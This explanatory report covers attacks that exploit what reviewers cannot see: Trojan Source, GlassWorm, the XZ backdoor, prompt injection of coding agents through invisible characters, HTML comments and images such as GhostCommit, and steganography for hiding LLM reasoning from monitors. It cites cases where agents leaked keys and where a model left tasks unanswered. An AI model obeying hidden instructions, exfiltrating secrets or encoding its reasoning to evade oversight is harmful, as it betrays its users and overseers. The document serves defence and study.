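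A forger could also start with a different document. According to Biometric Update, panellists at the iMARS workshop wanted other identity documents to have the same protection as passports, because false information can pass from a weakly controlled document into a passport application. Johannes Merkle of secunet added that checking applicants' biometrics at enrolment would help with later differential detection.

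### Whether trusted capture has reduced fraud

The German government has published figures on terminals and offices, but these do not show how many morphs the new rules have kept out. The interior ministry says in its presentation that the system prevents multiple identities and minimises fraud, but gives no counts from before and after the change. Even a fall in detected cases would be hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many morphs were being submitted before May 2025.

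The case for live enrolment therefore rests mainly on how it works. An applicant who cannot supply the photo cannot supply a morph, however good morphing software becomes. The argument is weaker for photos taken by private photographers, because it depends on how many of them would take a bribe or let someone else use their account.

Germany could test whether forgers are exploiting that weakness by running the same morph detector on photos from both routes and thoroughly investigating a random sample of the flagged photos from each. More confirmed morphs per thousand applications with photographers' photos would suggest that they are.

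## Source code that displays one program and runs another

Much of a software project's code comes from other people, including volunteers and developers of the free components it builds on. The usual safeguard is code review, in which a second programmer reads the source code, the text that programmers write, on a screen. A compiler, which translates source code into a program a computer can run, works from the numbers stored in the file. What the reviewer sees normally matches what the compiler processes, but an attacker can make them differ.

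### A comment that looks like code

Unicode, the standard behind nearly all digital text, includes invisible marks that control layout. Some of them switch the direction of the text, because Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left. If someone puts right-to-left marks around the letters "abc", the screen shows "cba", but the file still holds the letters in their original order. A writer can nest these marks to make whole groups of characters change places on the screen.

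Boucher and Anderson, in *Trojan Source*, turned this into an attack on code review in 2021. Compilers usually reject direction marks among a program's instructions but accept them in comments, which are notes for human readers, and in strings, the quoted text that a program handles as data. Display software arranges text without regard to where a comment ends, so a mark inside a comment can make part of the comment appear outside it. The attacker must choose a rearrangement that also looks like sensible code.

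Trojan Source's *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible* gives the example of a short program that records that the user is not an administrator. On screen, the program then appears to check whether the user is an administrator before printing "You are an admin," so a reviewer would expect it to print nothing. But in the file, the check is inside a comment. The compiler skips it, and the program prints the message for everyone.

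The trick also works in reverse, making an instruction look like part of a note. In another of Boucher and Anderson's examples, a function appears to subtract 50 from a bank balance of 100. The word "return", which ends a function, seems to be part of the descriptive note at the top. In the file, it is a live instruction just after the note, so the function ends there and the balance stays at 100.

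Boucher and Anderson made working examples in 12 programming languages. Copying and pasting preserves the marks, so a programmer who takes a few lines from a website could bring the attack into a project without any contact with the attacker.

Reading more closely does little to help, because the code on display differs from the code that runs. Many editors colour comments differently from code, and the colours sometimes looked odd around the marks. The cursor might also jump as it moved along the line. Boucher and Anderson doubted that most developers would notice these signs or work out their cause. An attacker could also try several versions in the target's editor and submit the one that looked most normal.

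### Look-alike letters and invisible characters

Homoglyphs are characters that look alike but have different character codes, such as the Latin H and the Cyrillic Н. An attacker can define two functions whose names look identical, one with each letter, and call the harmful one where a reviewer expects the other. This worked in 10 of the 12 languages. Boucher and Anderson suggest that a malicious copy of a password function could send the password to the attacker and then return the right answer.

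Some characters take up no space. If an attacker puts one into a string, a comparison between two apparently identical strings fails. Boucher and Anderson had little success with invisible characters in function names, because most compilers already rejected them. After they published the work, other programmers suggested using an invisible character to split the symbol that closes a comment. The comment then looks closed, but the compiler keeps skipping the lines below it.

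Software can easily find all these characters because their numbers are in the file. The same characters also confuse programs that process ordinary language. The attack grew out of earlier work in which such characters disrupted machine translation and filters for abusive text, according to *Trojan Source*, its announcement on Light Blue Touchpaper. Attackers can also use invisible text to give AI models instructions.

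### What suppliers fixed

Boucher and Anderson privately warned 19 software suppliers and gave them 99 days before publication. All 19 acknowledged the report and nine committed to a fix. Others dismissed the report quickly, often because the flaw did not resemble a kind they already knew.

The three code hosts in the tests, GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, began showing direction marks, and GitHub added a warning banner. Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code) now highlights both direction marks and possible homoglyphs. Vim, an older editor, already showed the marks as numbers. The Rust compiler now stops with an error when it finds unescaped direction marks, while GCC, a widely used C compiler, gives a warning. The team behind clang, LLVM's C compiler, put the check in a separate tool because it worried about speed. The Java team left the language unchanged and called the attack a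 problem for editors.

People who agree with the Java team argue that a compiler should only compile code, and that separate tools should check for suspicious text. Boucher and Anderson prefer a check in the compiler because it protects everyone who builds the program, whichever editor the reviewer used. Their case is stronger because a project cannot control which editors its volunteers use. An error is safer than a warning, which can scroll past unread.

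Such checks need not produce many false alarms. GitHub searched more than a billion public code changes from January to mid-October 2021 for direction marks that were opened but not closed. It found 7,444, about 7 in a million. Of these, 98.8% were false positives, such as badly formed text in right-to-left languages. The rest included JavaScript deliberately made hard to read with the marks, and public tests of the attack by two recipients of the confidential warning. Volunteers on the Rust project searched every package ever submitted to its public library and found no attack.

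### GlassWorm

Four years later, criminals were using invisible characters on a large scale. In October 2025, Koi Security (2025), a company that monitors software marketplaces, reported malicious VS Code extensions and named the campaign GlassWorm. Extensions are small add-ons such as colour themes and code formatters. The attackers had written their code in characters that editors display as blank space. According to Endor Labs' *How GlassWorm Exploited Unicode Shadows in VS Code Supply Chains*, editors still hid these characters even though the 2021 research had pushed platforms to act. Many of the earlier fixes were for direction marks, and GlassWorm used different characters.

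The malware stole passwords and access tokens for code hosts and tried to empty cryptocurrency wallets. Koi Security listed 13 affected extensions on Open VSX, a public registry run by the Eclipse Foundation, and one on Microsoft's marketplace. Truesec's *GlassWorm* reports that the seven extensions compromised on the first day had 35,800 downloads.

Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) confirms that the extensions were malicious but disputes two of Koi Security's claims. According to Eclipse, bots had inflated the download count, and GlassWorm was not a worm in the traditional sense because it did not spread by itself. Koi Security called it a worm because the attackers used stolen credentials to compromise more projects. Eclipse declared the incident closed on 21 October, but on 6 November Koi Security found three more infected extensions. It counted their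 roughly 10,000 downloads as infections, but a download isn't necessarily an infection, especially if bots inflated the count. Better evidence of harm came from the attackers' server, where Koi Security found a partial list of victims that included dozens of developers and organisations, as well as a government body in the Middle East.

In late November the attackers switched to compiled programs, which are hard to read but not invisible. In December they switched to encrypted code that waited 15 minutes before doing anything. Koi Security notes that most automated tests stop after five minutes. The December extensions had 50,000 downloads.

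Attacks using invisible characters returned in March 2026. *Glassworm Is Back* (Makari, 2026) reports at least 151 affected repositories on GitHub (a repository holds a project's files and their history). The harmful text came with plausible edits, such as small bug fixes in the project's own style. Makari suspects that the attackers used AI to write these edits, because tailoring so many by hand would be impractical. This is a reasonable inference, but Makari also says they may have reused earlier changes.

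OpenSourceMalware's *GlassWorm Invades GitHub, NPM, VS Code, and Python* combined this count with two other companies' reports, for a total of at least 433 repositories, packages and extensions. It linked them through shared servers and a cryptocurrency address that Koi Security had also published for the December wave. About 200 of these were Python repositories in which the attackers encoded the malware in ordinary visible text.

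In April, SecurityWeek's *Dozens of Open VSX Extension Clones Linked to GlassWorm Malware* (2026) reported another approach, in which an extension appears harmless until an update delivers malware. The security company Socket had found 73 copies of popular extensions, most of them of this kind, and at least six had already become malicious. The Hacker News (2026) gives Socket's total as more than 320 items since 21 December 2025.

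The security company CrowdStrike, with Google and the Shadowserver Foundation, cut the attackers off from infected machines on 26 May 2026. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) counts more than 300 poisoned GitHub repositories, consistent with OpenSourceMalware's total of about 350. The campaign may not be over. In October, Boychenko's *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders* (2026) described two malicious VS Code themes linked to GlassWorm, with thousands of installs.

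| Date | Source of the count | What it covers | Invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Koi Security | 14 extensions | Yes |
| November 2025 | Koi Security | 3 more extensions | Yes |
| December 2025 | Koi Security | 3 more extensions | No |
| March 2026 | Makari | At least 151 GitHub repositories | Yes |
| March 2026 | OpenSourceMalware | At least 433 items, including Makari's 151 | In some |
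| April 2026 | SecurityWeek | 73 extensions, at least 6 of them active | Not reported |
| Early 2025 to May 2026 | CrowdStrike | More than 300 GitHub repositories | Not reported |

These counts overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate the total. None of them says how many machines the attackers controlled.

They also don't show how often invisible text fooled a reviewer. In the March repositories, the malware was invisible, but the short piece of code that decoded and ran it was not. A careful reviewer could have asked why a program was running an apparently empty string. Many of the changes were probably never reviewed, though. CrowdStrike reports that the attackers used stolen credentials to force changes directly into projects' main versions. The Eclipse Foundation acknowledges in *Strengthening supply-chain security in Open VSX* that Open VSX had relied mainly on investigating extensions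 after publication.

### The files nobody read in XZ Utils

The XZ Utils backdoor of 2024 was hidden somewhere reviewers seldom look. XZ Utils is a set of free file-compression tools included in most Linux systems. Over more than two years, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work and became one of its maintainers, the people who approve changes and publish new versions. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 then contained a backdoor that let the holder of a secret key run commands on some servers through SSH, the standard tool for logging in remotely.

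Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, described how the xz backdoor worked in a message to the oss-security mailing list in March 2024. The harmful code was in the public repository, disguised as two compressed test files. Compression projects keep broken files to check that the software handles them properly, so strange data in a test file attracts little attention. Freund noticed that no test in version 5.6.0 used the two files.

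The files did nothing by themselves. The script that extracted the code and added it to the program was not in the repository but in the release package, which Linux distributors download to build their own copies. A reviewer who studied every change in the repository would therefore not have seen the line that started the attack. Release packages normally contain extra tool-generated files, which few people read.

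This was mainly an attention gap, because anyone could have opened and read the script. Opening the test files would have helped much less, since compressed data looks like noise to a person. Freund found the backdoor only because SSH logins on his machine took about half a second too long. By then the new versions had reached several test releases of Linux, but few of the stable ones that most servers use.

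### How well reviewers find flaws they can see

Reviewers miss a lot even when all the code is visible. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known security flaws. Nobody found all seven. As with the passport professionals, more experienced reviewers were not necessarily better. Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more that did not exist, which suggests that they differed partly in how willing they were to report a flaw.

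In a larger experiment, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz and colleagues (2021) gave 146 people code that made the well-known mistake of accepting outside data without checking that it is safe. Of these people, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. Many who missed the flaw at first found it after being warned that it was there, but 60 people (41%) still could not.

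In *Less is More* (2022), Braz and colleagues asked some of 150 participants to focus on security while reviewing, which made them eight times as likely to find the flaw. Giving them a security checklist as well brought no significant further improvement. Prompting also mattered in the passport experiments, where very few passers-by mentioned image editing until somebody asked about it.

No author in these experiments was trying to deceive the reviewer, so reviewers would probably miss deliberate attacks more often than the results suggest. A backdoor can be as small as one missing character. In 2003 someone tried to give themselves full control of machines running Linux by writing "=", which changes a value, where a reader would expect "==", which compares two values. Boucher and Anderson cite this as a case in which experienced developers saw the flaw, but the developers were looking at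 that line because an automatic check had found that one copy of the Linux code did not match the main one.

A team can estimate its own miss rate by planting known flaws and counting how many its reviewers miss, since these results don't give a rate for any particular team.

### Repairing the review

Software should first check each change for special characters and reject them or make them visible, because every later reading depends on this step. It blocks unclosed direction marks and names that mix alphabets before a person sees the change. A program that needs to print such a character can use an escape sequence, a visible code that stands for it. Boucher and Anderson would allow properly closed direction marks, so that people can still write comments in Hebrew or Arabic.

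Other invisible characters need a more selective rule. Those in GlassWorm included variation selectors, which also have legitimate uses, such as choosing how an emoji looks. The check should therefore allow one selector after an emoji but flag thousands in a row. The project should repeat the check when it builds the program, in case someone with stolen credentials has bypassed the review. This catches known tricks for making code display differently from how it runs, but it doesn't catch malware in compiled or encrypted form, which the GlassWorm attackers switched to within weeks.

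A "diff" lists what changed between two versions of a project. Reviewers usually see a tidied version, in which the code host may collapse long or automatically generated files. Reviewing the raw diff avoids this problem because it includes every changed file. The release package also needs to be compared with the repository. In the XZ case, that comparison would have exposed the extra script, though among many generated files that were supposed to be there.

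Reviewers still can't read compressed or compiled files. A project can ask contributors for a readable script that generates each test file, or keep test files off the machine that builds the program. Reviewers will also miss flaws in the code they can read, at roughly the rates found in the experiments.

A distributor can **build from reviewed source** instead of accepting a package that a maintainer made on their own computer. It downloads the exact version that reviewers approved and generates everything else itself. This would have left the XZ test files harmless, because the script that activated them was not in the repository. It does not help if the reviewers approved malicious code or if an attacker controls the build machine. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, malware on the company's build machine replaced a source file during the build.

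A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Programmers first have to remove harmless differences, such as the recorded time of the build. Several groups can then build the program separately and compare their files. If an attacker has tampered with one group's machine to alter the program, that group's file will not match the others.

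A match shows only that everyone built the same thing. If every group had used the poisoned XZ package under the same conditions, they would all have produced the same backdoor. A match wouldn't reveal a Trojan Source attack either, because every compiler reads the bytes in the file rather than the text displayed on the reviewer's screen.

The groups might also share a bad compiler. Ken Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor to other programs and also adds the trick to every new copy of itself. The compiler's source code can be perfectly clean. David A. Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proposed testing it with a second compiler from an unrelated source. Let s be the source code of the suspect compiler A, let T be the second compiler, and let T(s) mean the program that T produces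 from s. The test has two steps:

B₁ = T(s)

B₂ = B₁(s)

B₁ will usually differ from A, because two compilers rarely translate the same source in the same way. But if T has not been tampered with, B₁ should behave as s specifies. When B₁ compiles s, the result, B₂, should be identical to A, provided that A has not been tampered with and can reproduce itself exactly. A mismatch means that someone has tampered with A or that the build is not reproducible. If B₂ and A match, A can contain the trick only if T, or something else used in the test, contains it too. The test doesn't check whether s itself is safe, so people still have to review it.

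All four steps apply only to the program as it was built. Some of the extensions cloned in April 2026 fetched their malware from the internet after installation, so it would have gone undetected even if the program matched its source exactly. To prevent this, a code editor would have to stop extensions from downloading and running new code, or put every update through the same checks as the first version.

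## Hidden instructions to AI models in files that people approve

A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is supposed to work on as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. A sentence in a bug report or a code comment can therefore act as a command, whereas a compiler skips comments and accepts instructions only in the grammar of its programming language. Security researchers call it prompt injection when someone places text in the material a model works on so that the model takes it as an instruction.

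The danger is greatest with coding agents, AI models that read a software project and edit files or run commands in it. On GitHub, agents now sort bug reports, review proposed changes and write code, and many of them have access keys to the project. Anyone with an account can file a bug report. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, point out that a maintainer and an agent reading the same report may see different content.

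### How text reaches the model but not the reviewer

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens (common words, pieces of words or single bytes) and replaces each with a number. The tokeniser works from the character codes in the file, so even an invisible character becomes one or more tokens. *Out of Sight* (2026) adds such characters to web pages to protect them from AI crawlers. The characters disturb the model's processing but don't change how the page looks to people.

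Unicode also contains "tag" characters, which correspond to English letters, digits and punctuation but are normally invisible. Someone can write a whole sentence in them, and some models can decode it. A simpler way to hide text is to put it in an HTML comment, a note in a page's source that browsers don't display. White letters on a white PDF page also work, because software that extracts the text ignores its colour.

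Pictures can also contain words. Very faint words create a perception gap for the reviewer. Resizing creates a display gap, because many systems shrink a large image before the model processes it, and the smaller version may show different words. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, tested six models on 300 images that each contained two texts, one in sharp outlines and one in soft shading. At 512 pixels across, the models usually read the outlined text and almost never the shaded one. At 64 pixels the outlines disappeared, and the models read the shaded text in 94% to 100% of the images. These results show that resizing can affect which text a model reads, although the study did not test an attack.

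### The 2025 disclosures

In August 2025 the security blog Embrace The Red described three coding agents that followed instructions written in tag characters. The posts are *Amp Code*, *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* and *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*.

| Product | Reported to vendor | Effect in the demonstration | Vendor's response |
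|---|---|---|---|
| Google Jules | 26 May 2025 | Added an unwanted function to a program and ran it | No fix by 15 August 2025 |
| Amp (Sourcegraph) | 14 June 2025 | Found a secret key and sent it to an outside server | Quick fix that appears to clean the input |
| Amazon Q Developer | 5 July 2025 | Followed hidden text in a file and, through a second flaw, ran code of the attacker's choice | Resolved by 8 August 2025, with no public advisory |

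In the Jules demonstration, the visible bug report asked only for a harmless comment in the code. Jules wrote a plan, which the product approved automatically, and then carried out both the visible request and the hidden one. Anyone who expanded the plan's steps could have read about the extra function.

The vendors had not agreed on who should fix the problem. The blog's author had reported the underlying behaviour to Google in February 2024. By his account, OpenAI was the only major vendor that removed tag characters before they reached its models, and Anthropic did not intend to change how its models handled them. Companies that built products on Claude or Gemini therefore had to filter out the characters on their own.

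The attacks did not always work, but a short visible phrase in front of the hidden text made them more reliable. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) measured how much such help matters by giving five models trivia questions, each with a different answer hidden in invisible characters. Models that could not run code and had no hint gave the hidden answer at most 1.1% of the time. When they could run code but still had no hint, the rate was 0% to 11%. When the prompt also explained how to decode the characters, the most susceptible models gave the hidden answer 98% to 100% of the time. Graves put his hints in the system prompt, which an attacker who controls only a document cannot normally write, but the visible phrases in the blog's demonstrations partly served the same purpose.

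In these tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost never followed instructions written in tag characters. But with code and hints, it followed instructions in a second invisible encoding about 70% of the time. Graves suspects the cause is a difference between the companies' tokenisers. If OpenAI was still removing tag characters, as the blog reported, that would be a simpler explanation, and it would mean that the filter missed the characters used in the second encoding.

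Many projects also keep a rules file, which tells coding agents what conventions to follow. Agents are supposed to obey these files, so one hidden line can affect every later task. Nakibly and Babo cite a March 2025 disclosure by Pillar Security of invisible text in rules files for GitHub Copilot and Cursor. They also cite an experiment in which such poisoned files took over AI code editors. The highest success rate was 84%.

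GitHub's Copilot Chat had a similar weakness, which GitHub has fixed. According to eSecurity Planet's *GitHub Copilot Flaw Exposed Private Code in CamoLeak*, the researcher Omer Mayraz hid instructions in the description of a proposed change and showed that they could make Copilot Chat leak source code and secrets from private projects.

### A count of real attacks

Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments on GitHub, most of them from June to September 2026. They found hidden text meant for AI models in 2,281 of them, but only 43 of these were attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items searched.

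The attackers seem to have chosen their targets carefully. In 24 cases they addressed a specific agent that the project ran, and 19 attacks targeted projects of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. The most common goal was to steal the agent's access keys. Other attackers wanted the agent to do an unrelated job or issue a false verdict, for example that a bug report had already passed a safety check. In July 2026 someone filed an ordinary-looking report about Google's Gemini CLI and used a hidden comment in it to tell the duplicate-checking agent to copy an access key somewhere it could leak from.

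On 10 November, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and unchanged. Some were in reports that maintainers had closed, but any agent can still read the text of a closed report.

The search of bug reports, proposed changes and comments covered only HTML comments, so it doesn't measure how common invisible characters are there. Nakibly and Babo searched the introductory pages of two million popular projects for more techniques. They found text aimed at AI models in 107 projects, of which 105 used HTML comments and only one used invisible characters, the method most prominent in earlier demonstrations.

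They also replayed the 43 attacks on five models, using fake tools to prevent harm. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, followed eight of them at least in part. GPT-5.6 Terra and the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus versions of Claude 5.5 followed none. Opus gave no answer in 22 of the 43 cases, which stops the attack but leaves the real task undone. They ran each attack only once per model, and a project's own setup could make a model safer or less safe. Because all 43 attacks used HTML comments, the replay does not show whether these newer models still follow instructions written in invisible characters.

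### GhostCommit and other attacks in images

The GhostCommit attack of July 2026 put a harmful instruction in an image instead of using invisible text. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* names its inventors as Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City, who published it on a page titled *We put the exploit in a picture*. In their demonstration, a proposed change added the image and a rules file that sent coding agents to it.

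The attack took effect later, when a developer asked an agent to do a routine task. The agent opened the image and copied the project's passwords and keys into the new code in disguised form. If the project was public, anyone could then collect them.

This is an attention gap, since a person who opened the image could have read it. People seldom open images in a code review, and the AI reviewers Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit skipped them by default. When the researchers instead used plain text for an explicit instruction to steal the keys, both tools flagged it immediately, according to *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents*, from Cyber Security News. Chattopadhyay and Ediga also examined 6,480 proposed changes in 300 very active public projects. Of the accepted changes, 73% had no substantive review by a person or a program, so many attackers would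 not have needed an image.

The result depended more on the coding tool than on the model. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet leaked the secrets in Cursor and Google's Antigravity but refused in Anthropic's Claude Code. Every other model the researchers tried in Claude Code also refused. A tool decides which files to load and what the model may do with them, so a buyer has to test the tool and model together.

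Other demonstrations used pictures with text that people cannot see. Antipov (2026), in *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ*, describes a demonstration by the company DeepKeep in which an image that looks blank can make a model create an extra administrator account. Willison, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, discusses similar findings by the security team at the browser maker Brave about Perplexity's Comet and other browsers in which an AI model acts for the user. Opening the image would help a reviewer detect GhostCommit, but not these attacks.

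### Papers and job applications

Some scientists have put hidden instructions in their own papers in case a peer reviewer gives the paper to an AI model. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported 17 preprints with text in white or tiny letters, some of it with instructions to give only a positive review. Because the page looks normal to a human reader, a reviewer who pastes the file into a chatbot passes the instruction on without knowing it.

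Job applicants also hide instructions in their résumés. Nakibly and Babo cite a 2026 study that found them in about 1% of real résumés, a far higher rate than for attacks on GitHub. An applicant has an obvious motive and controls the whole document, which may explain the difference. Hidden instructions in papers and résumés are a problem for an organisation that uses AI to save its reviewers time, because the person who would notice a bad paper or a weak candidate may rely on the model's summary.

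### Text that people read and models misread

People can sometimes easily read text that a model can't. A Cyrillic "а" looks like a Latin "a", but a tokeniser may break a familiar word that contains it into rare pieces. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested such letters on a program that detects AI-written text. The program caught every unaltered sample, but it missed 13% when about 15 characters per text were replaced with look-alikes, and 41% when 60 were replaced.

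In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, Maddula (2026) rewrote 300 harmful requests in six ways and gave them to five small open models. The models misunderstood 0.3% of the original requests, 0.7% of those with invisible characters, 6.3% of those with look-alike letters and 36.5% of those with digits in place of letters. One model read a disguised "step-by-step" as the dimensions of a picture, 573 by 573 pixels.

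A model can appear to behave well because it has misunderstood a harmful request. The models had given 343 harmful answers to the original requests. When Maddula replaced letters with digits, 242 of these became misunderstandings and only 67 became safe answers. Counting only harmful answers would have made the models look much safer. The rewritten requests also contained emojis, so the letter substitutions may not have caused all the confusion. Larger models may also cope better.

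İncidelen and colleagues provide a clearer case because they tested recent commercial models and people on the same images. Ten people read the shaded text correctly in 96% of the full-size images. No model read more than 1% correctly, even with instructions on where to look. *AIRRI* (2026) tried to create this difference deliberately, with patterns meant to keep text readable for people but not for machines. The experts it interviewed found its most machine-resistant striped design the easiest to read. An AI reviewer could miss a message written in such a pattern, even though an employee would notice it.

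### Stripping hidden text or showing it

The first defence is to remove hidden text before the model receives it. This prevents the model from reading text that the person can't see, provided the filter recognises that kind of text. In the replay by Nakibly and Babo, none of the five models followed an attack once the HTML comments were removed. Trend Micro reported in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 87.5% of the invisible instructions in a standard test, and none when Trend Micro's filter was on. Trend Micro sells the filter, but its result agrees with the replay.

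Filters can easily miss some hidden instructions. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* says that GitHub removes hidden characters such as HTML comments before passing text to that agent. But Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) showed that an earlier filter missed text in another kind of web markup. As in source code, some invisible characters have legitimate uses, so Graves recommends filtering out the patterns that carry messages. Look-alike letters need a separate table of substitutions because standard Unicode clean-up leaves Cyrillic letters unchanged.

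Stripping all hidden text would also remove text that honest users include for a purpose. Of the 2,281 items in the GitHub count, 2,238 were not attacks. Most of these were markers that projects used to coordinate their own agents, and others were instructions for an AI reviewer to write in Japanese or for agents to leave a section for humans. Nakibly and Babo therefore suggest removing hidden text written by outsiders and keeping text written by a project's own members. However, the thieves behind GlassWorm used stolen accounts, and this filter would keep hidden text posted from those accounts.

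The second defence is to show the reviewer exactly what the model received. GitHub requires this of its own agents, which display the files they use and try to remove invisible text. For a picture, the reviewer would need to see the resized version and any words that software can extract from it. This defence reveals content that the reviewer would otherwise not be shown, and it can help with faint text, but somebody still has to look. With the Jules plan, for example, the warning was on the screen, but the product didn't wait for anyone to read it.

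### Limiting what the agent can do

Limiting an agent's permissions does not close any of the gaps, but it reduces the damage when a hidden instruction gets through. An agent that labels bug reports has to read them and add labels, but it does not need a key that can change the code. Nakibly and Babo advise keeping such keys away from any task that an outsider can start. They also warn against letting a model's verdict alone open a security gate.

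GitHub already limits what its cloud agent can do. The agent can send code only to separate branches, and automated jobs don't run until someone with write access approves them. The person who gave the agent the task cannot approve the result. GitHub also blocks unauthorised outside connections by default and destroys the agent's working environment after each session.

OECD's *GhostApproval Symlink Flaw Enables Remote Code Execution via AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz found that symlinks, which are files that point to other files, could make six coding assistants edit files outside the area they were confined to. Only some of the vendors had released a fix.

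Permissions also cannot stop harm done through the agent's normal work. One attack in the GitHub count targeted a small game whose owner has an agent build features that players request. A player asked for a new command, with hidden text instructing the agent to make the command secretly award that player a million points. The agent needs permission to write code, so someone reviewing the code must catch the extra line.

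### An AI model as a second reader

An AI reviewer can read every line of every change, so it mainly remedies the attention gap. It can also notice text that the screen hides. In the replay, Claude Sonnet 5.5 pointed out the hidden instruction in 24 of the 43 attacks and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 12, although they had been given a different task. But GhostCommit got past two AI reviewers that never opened the image, so a project should check which kinds of file its reviewer skips.

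False alarms are a serious problem when attacks are so rare. Nakibly and Babo used two OpenAI models to sort the hidden text, then checked the results by hand. Of 1,019 items that the stronger model had labelled as attacks, only 32 were. It had labelled another 11 real attacks as something milder. Its list of attacks was therefore 97% false alarms and missed at least a quarter of the real attacks.

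A second model that reads the file is exposed to the same hidden instructions. GPT-5.6 Luna followed four of the eight attacks that tried to forge a verdict. Nakibly and Babo protected their own sorting models by marking the hidden text as data and telling the models never to obey it. This reduces the risk but relies on the models keeping data and instructions apart.

An attacker may not need to hide anything. Pipeline Mag's *AI Code Reviewers Can Coach Attackers to Approval* (2026), an AI-generated article, describes an experiment in which attackers revised harmful code in response to an AI reviewer's comments until it was approved. They succeeded 20.8% of the time when the reviewer gave full explanations and 11.9% when it gave only a verdict. The article also reports that GitHub now lets Copilot's approval count towards the number of approvals a change needs. A project that wants AI review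 to supplement human review should let the AI block a change or ask for a closer look, but still require a person's approval.

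## Ordinary-looking text that carries a hidden message

A filter that removes invisible characters from a file will not remove a coded message contained in the visible words.

### What counts as steganography

Encryption makes a message unreadable to outsiders, but they can usually see that somebody is sending one, and a government can block it. Steganography hides the existence of the message. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the task with a puzzle Simmons published in 1984. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, and a warden reads all their letters. An encrypted letter would reveal that they had something to hide, so they need innocent-looking letters from which only the other prisoner can extract the plan.

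Text can be hard to follow without carrying a hidden message. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of it is strangely worded. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a passage from OpenAI's o3 worded so oddly that nobody can say whether it is a code or a harmless habit left over from training. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, reserve the term "encoded reasoning" for cases in which a model uses steganography to hide relevant steps of its reasoning. Strange wording alone does not show that a model is doing this, and a well-hidden message would not look strange.

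### The limit on any inspector

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's job as a statistical test. Let C(x) be the probability of a text x when the sender is hiding nothing, and S(x) its probability when the sender is hiding a message. The relative entropy between the two is

D = Σ C(x) · log₂( C(x) / S(x) )

where the sum runs over all possible texts. D is measured in bits, and it is zero only if every text is equally likely in both cases.

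Now let f be an inspector's false alarm rate and h the hit rate. Examining a text cannot add information to it, so

f · log₂( f / h ) + (1 − f) · log₂( (1 − f) / (1 − h) ) ≤ D

The left side is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart. If D is 0.1 bits, an inspector who wrongly flags 1% of ordinary texts can catch at most about 10% of those with a hidden message. If D is zero, the hit rate must equal the false alarm rate, so d′ is zero. The limit is the same for a person, a program or a committee of both, because it depends only on the two sets of probabilities.

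The example concerns a single text. If the sender hides messages in 100 independent texts, each with a D of 0.1, the values add up to 10 bits. By the formula, an inspector with the same false alarm rate could then detect the sender at most 99.9% of the time. This is why a censor has a better chance with hundreds of postcards than with one. But if D is exactly zero, collecting more texts doesn't help.

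### How a sender can reach zero

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program uses random numbers to pick one according to those probabilities. Someone who controls that program can replace the random numbers with an encrypted message. Well-encrypted bits look random, so each token still appears as often as it otherwise would. A recipient with the same model and key can recover the message from the text.

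The sender has to know the probabilities. Nobody can calculate them exactly for human letters, but a language model computes them for its own text at every step. Yan and colleagues compare six methods with security proofs, four of which leave the probabilities unchanged.

These methods are harder to use than the proofs suggest. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) reports that one of the four sometimes delivers wrong bits and needs too much computation to use easily with a full vocabulary. The recipient's tokeniser may also divide the text differently from the sender's, which garbles the message. Of six remedies in the survey, only one rules out such errors without changing the probabilities.

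A program can also fail to meet the guarantee proved for its method, because computers round the probabilities. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Cao and colleagues on detecting hidden messages from flaws caused by limited numerical precision.

The proofs also assume that the inspector expects text from that model. If the prisoners' letters are supposed to be in their own words, the warden might notice that a machine wrote them, even without seeing any sign of the hidden message.

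### How much a text can hold

The sender can use only the choices that the model leaves open. Entropy measures how open a choice is:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible next token. Two equally likely tokens give 1 bit of entropy. If one token has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. To fit in more, a sender would have to pick the unlikely token too often, which would raise D and give the inspector something to detect. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) describes a perfectly secure method whose capacity approaches the entropy of the text as the text gets longer.

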